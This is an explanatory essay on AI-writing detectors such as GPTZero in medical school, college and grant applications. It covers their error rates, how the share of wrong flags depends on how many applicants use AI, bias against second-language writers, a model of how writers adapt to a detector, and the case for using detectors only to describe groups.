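Independent tests of GPTZero, a widely used commercial detector, have given very different results. A 2023 test on 50 medical texts found a sensitivity of 65%, a false positive rate of 10% and an overall accuracy of 80%. These figures imply that GPTZero caught 13 of 20 AI-written texts and flagged 3 of 30 human ones. With so few human texts, the true false positive rate could have been anywhere from about 2% to 27%. A much larger test from 2025, Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that GPTZero missed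 between 0.2% and 3% of AI-written texts, depending on the model that wrote them, and flagged fewer than 1% of human ones. Spies and colleagues, who cite both tests, note that the larger one included resumes.

These results come from texts with a known author, either a person or a model. Many applicants write a draft, have a chatbot revise it and then change some of it back. Neither "human" nor "AI" is a correct label for such a text, and a detector can enforce a rule that allows polishing but not drafting only if it can tell the two apart. Telling a chatbot to write more like a person also makes its text harder to detect.

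### A test on medical school essays

Spies and colleagues ran GPTZero on 6,000 essays that applicants had sent to one US medical school. Half came from the 2021–22 cycle, before ChatGPT, and half from 2023–24, when applicants had to certify that they hadn't used AI. For each essay, the detector gave a probability that a person had written all of it.

The researchers first tested the detector on texts of known origin. It gave 104 essays by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet a median 0.01 probability of being human-written, and five human essays from the researchers' own files a median of 0.93. Real applicants' personal statements from before ChatGPT had a median of only 0.83, so the five human essays were easier to classify than the statements the detector would be used on in practice.

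In the later cycle, the median for personal statements fell to 0.77. The share with a probability below 0.5, which the detector classified as more likely than not to involve AI, rose from 2.7% to 12.3%. Almost no applicants could have used a chatbot in 2021, so 2.7% is a good estimate of the false positive rate at this cutoff. That is well above the rate of less than 1% in the larger benchmark, which may have used a different cutoff.

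Spies and colleagues conclude that about 10% of essays were written with AI help. That figure assumes that the detector misses almost nothing. If $f$ is the share of essays flagged, $e$ the false positive rate and $s$ the sensitivity, the share of essays that involve AI is

$$\frac{f-e}{s-e}.$$

The estimated rate of AI use is 10% if the detector caught 97% of cases, 15% if it caught 65%, as in the 2023 test, and 26% if it caught only 40% because applicants edited the chatbot's text well. The study therefore supports an estimate of at least 10%, and the true rate could be much higher. Some applicants clearly used AI despite the certification, although more might have done so without it.

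Acting on a single flag would be risky, based on the same figures. The detector flagged 123 of 1,000 personal statements in 2023–24. If its false positive rate was still 2.7%, between 20 and 24 of the flagged applicants, or roughly one in six to one in five, had written their essays without AI.

Essays for the school's own secondary application showed more signs of AI use than the personal statement that goes to every school. Applicants write many of these essays on short deadlines, so Spies and colleagues suggest that schools consider whether the essays are necessary. Their study found no link between signs of AI use and family background, unlike the study of college applicants with and without fee waivers.

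It also found no significant link with admission, and the researchers conclude that AI gave applicants no apparent advantage. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference in either direction. The odds of an interview were 1.61 times as high for an essay the detector rated certainly human as for one it rated certainly not human (95% interval 0.87 to 3.02). For acceptance, the interval for the same ratio was 0.46 to 2.96. These results are compatible with the lower admission odds that Lee and colleagues found for college essays with more signs of AI.

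### How many flags are wrong

The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on how many applicants use AI as well as on the detector's error rate, so an admissions office can't calculate it from the error rate alone. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants use AI and the detector catches 90% of them, or 1,800. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 80 of the 8,000 who wrote their own essays, so 80 of its 1,880 flags are wrong, or about 4%. With a false positive rate of 5%, 400 of 2,200 flags are wrong, or about 18%.

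| Applicants who use AI | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 500 | 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 500 | 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |

If only 500 applicants use AI, then at the higher error rate more than half of the flags are wrong. A strict ban that most applicants obey therefore makes each flag less reliable.

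A detector with a low false positive rate can still wrongly flag many applications. If NIH ran a detector with a 1% false positive rate on 33,640 applications that scientists had all written themselves, it would wrongly flag about 336. NIH doesn't name a detector or give an error rate in its notice, so applicants can't work out their risk of being wrongly flagged.

The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of essays. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, someone who writes ten different essays without AI has a 9.6% chance of having at least one flagged. If the applicant sends one essay to ten colleges that use the same detector, the risk stays at 1%, but a false flag counts against them at all ten.

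### Applicants who learned English later

*GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reported that detectors often mistook these writers' work for AI text, probably because people use a narrower range of words and sentence structures in a second language, which makes their writing more predictable.

It is less clear how far newer detectors share this bias. In the medical school study, the detector's estimated probability of human authorship was about 9 percentage points lower for applicants who were not US citizens, after controlling for other characteristics. Spies and colleagues note that these applicants may have used AI more, perhaps to correct their English, or that the detector may have misjudged their writing. The difference was not significant among applicants who had submitted all three types of essay. Citizenship is also a rough stand-in for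 native language, since many foreign applicants grew up speaking English and many citizens didn't.

The published comparison of citizens' and non-citizens' essays covers only 2023–24. The researchers could run a better test with their data from 2021–22, when AI use can't explain a difference between the groups. If the detector also gave non-citizens' essays lower scores in that cycle, it was misjudging them.

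A detector with a low average error rate can still cause serious problems for a small group. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,000 honest applicants in the earlier example write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them and 1% of the rest. It then wrongly flags 170 people, or about 2% of honest applicants. Of those 170, 100 are second-language writers, who make up only an eighth of the honest applicants.

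### How applicants respond to a detector

So far, these calculations have treated applicants' writing as fixed. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, model people who change how they write to avoid a detector. In the model, a text has several attributes, and the detector measures only one of them, such as the number of stock phrases. It flags the text if that attribute, $z_1$, is above a threshold $\nu$. The writer gives a share $\alpha$ of the work to a language model, so the draft $m(\alpha)$ is a mix of what she would write alone and what the model would write. She can then edit the draft into a final text $z$. She chooses $\alpha$ and $z$ to maximize

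$$Q(z)-\beta\,\mathbf{1}[z_1>\nu]-\gamma(1-\alpha)-C(m(\alpha),z),$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the text, $\beta$ is the penalty for a flag, $\gamma$ is the extra effort of writing everything herself and $C$ is the effort of editing.

A detector can lead such a writer to use AI more. Suppose she either writes a whole letter herself or has the model write it. Her letter would contain 4 stock phrases and the model's would contain 10, and each phrase lowers the quality by 1 point. The model's letter is otherwise slightly better. Without a detector, she writes the letter herself, because the model's 6 extra phrases outweigh that advantage. Now suppose a detector flags any letter with more than 2 stock phrases, and the penalty is high enough that she would edit either draft down to 2. The model's letter would then be slightly better than hers, so she would use the model.

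| | Her own letter | The model's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Quality apart from stock phrases | 20 | 22 |
| Effort of writing | −3 | 0 |
| Stock phrases, no detector | −4 | −10 |
| **Total without a detector** | **13** | **12** |
| Stock phrases left after editing | −2 | −2 |
| Effort of editing | −5 | −9 |
| **Total with a detector** | **10** | **11** |

An applicant might write her own letter because a model's stock phrases would spoil it. If a detector is introduced, she has to check the letter for stock phrases and remove them even if she wrote it herself, so the model's main weakness matters less and she lets it write the draft. A harsher penalty doesn't change this, because she avoids the penalty by editing.

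Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that such writers exist whenever extra stock phrases add little enough to the work of editing a draft, relative to how much they lower its quality if it is left unedited. They also prove that a detector never increases AI use if editing can't fool it, or if it looks for a feature that improves a text, such as polish. But a detector that penalizes polish gives people a reason to add typos.

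A detector can also make writing worse, even if it penalizes a real fault. Suppose that, apart from stock phrases, the model's letter is now worth 32 points and the writer's own is worth 20. The detector flags only letters with more than 6 stock phrases, and a flag carries a 10-point penalty. Removing a phrase takes 3 points of effort. Without the detector, the writer uses the model's letter, whose stock phrases lower its quality from 32 to 22. With the detector, her best choice is to give the model a third of the work. The resulting letter has exactly 6 stock phrases and is worth 24 points apart from them, so its quality is 18. It has fewer stock phrases than the model's letter but also loses some of the model's better arguments.

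These proofs show what can happen but not how often. For other writers in the same model, a detector improves quality or makes no difference. The model also assumes that people know the exact threshold, which few applicants do, and that removing a stock phrase takes the same effort whoever wrote it.

The effect on the detected attribute itself is simpler. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the attribute never falls when people gain access to a language model and never rises when a detector is then introduced. To see whether real writing follows this pattern, they examined abstracts of computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2013 to 2025. In each of nine three-year periods, they took the 100 words whose frequency had changed most and used a language model to separate style words from topic words. Many more style words rose and then fell in frequency in 2022–2025 than in any earlier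 period, while the change for topic words was much smaller.

The researchers observed a fall in words like "delve" but do not claim that detection caused it. Authors may have deleted such words once readers began to associate them with ChatGPT, or newer models may use them less. In either case, the fall is poor evidence that people use AI less. In the example with the table, the letter written without AI has 4 stock phrases, and the version written entirely by AI has 2. If applicants learn which words to avoid, studies that estimate AI use from vocabulary, such as those of college essays and grant proposals, will produce estimates that are too low for later years.

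### The case for using detectors

Evaluators without a detector still suspect applicants of using AI, and they guess badly. The recruiters who tried to guess which cover letters involved ChatGPT did no better than chance. Readers in Vaccaro and colleagues' study of medical school essays, cited by Spies and colleagues, couldn't tell human essays from AI-written ones either. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag far fewer honest applicants than readers who act on a hunch. UKRI's ban on speculation avoids both kinds of error, but only if assessors can stop wondering whether an applicant used AI.

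Enforcement also protects people who obey the rules. If a college bans AI but never checks, the ban restrains only honest applicants, who must compete against those who ignore it. This argument is strongest where AI help improves an applicant's chances, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

Detectors are most useful for describing groups. A false positive rate that is unacceptable for judging one person matters little in an estimate for thousands of essays, because researchers can measure the rate on older texts and subtract it. The medical school study made this correction possible. Spies and colleagues recommend using detectors only to describe groups. They suggest that if many applicants seem to use AI on one essay question, the school could replace the question instead of penalizing the applicants.

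A college could compromise by treating a flag as a reason to talk to the applicant. In the example with 1,880 flags, the 80 honest applicants would have to answer questions about their essays but would not automatically lose their places. But the college would have to hold nearly 1,900 conversations, and someone who used a chatbot may still know the essay well.

UKRI plans to verify some applicants in person without relying on a detector. The measures it is introducing from October 2026 include interviews for higher-risk awards, in which applicants may not use generative AI. It will also run a retrospective trial comparing an AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. Because scientists wrote those applications for human reviewers, the trial can't show how they would write if they knew an AI would read their proposals.
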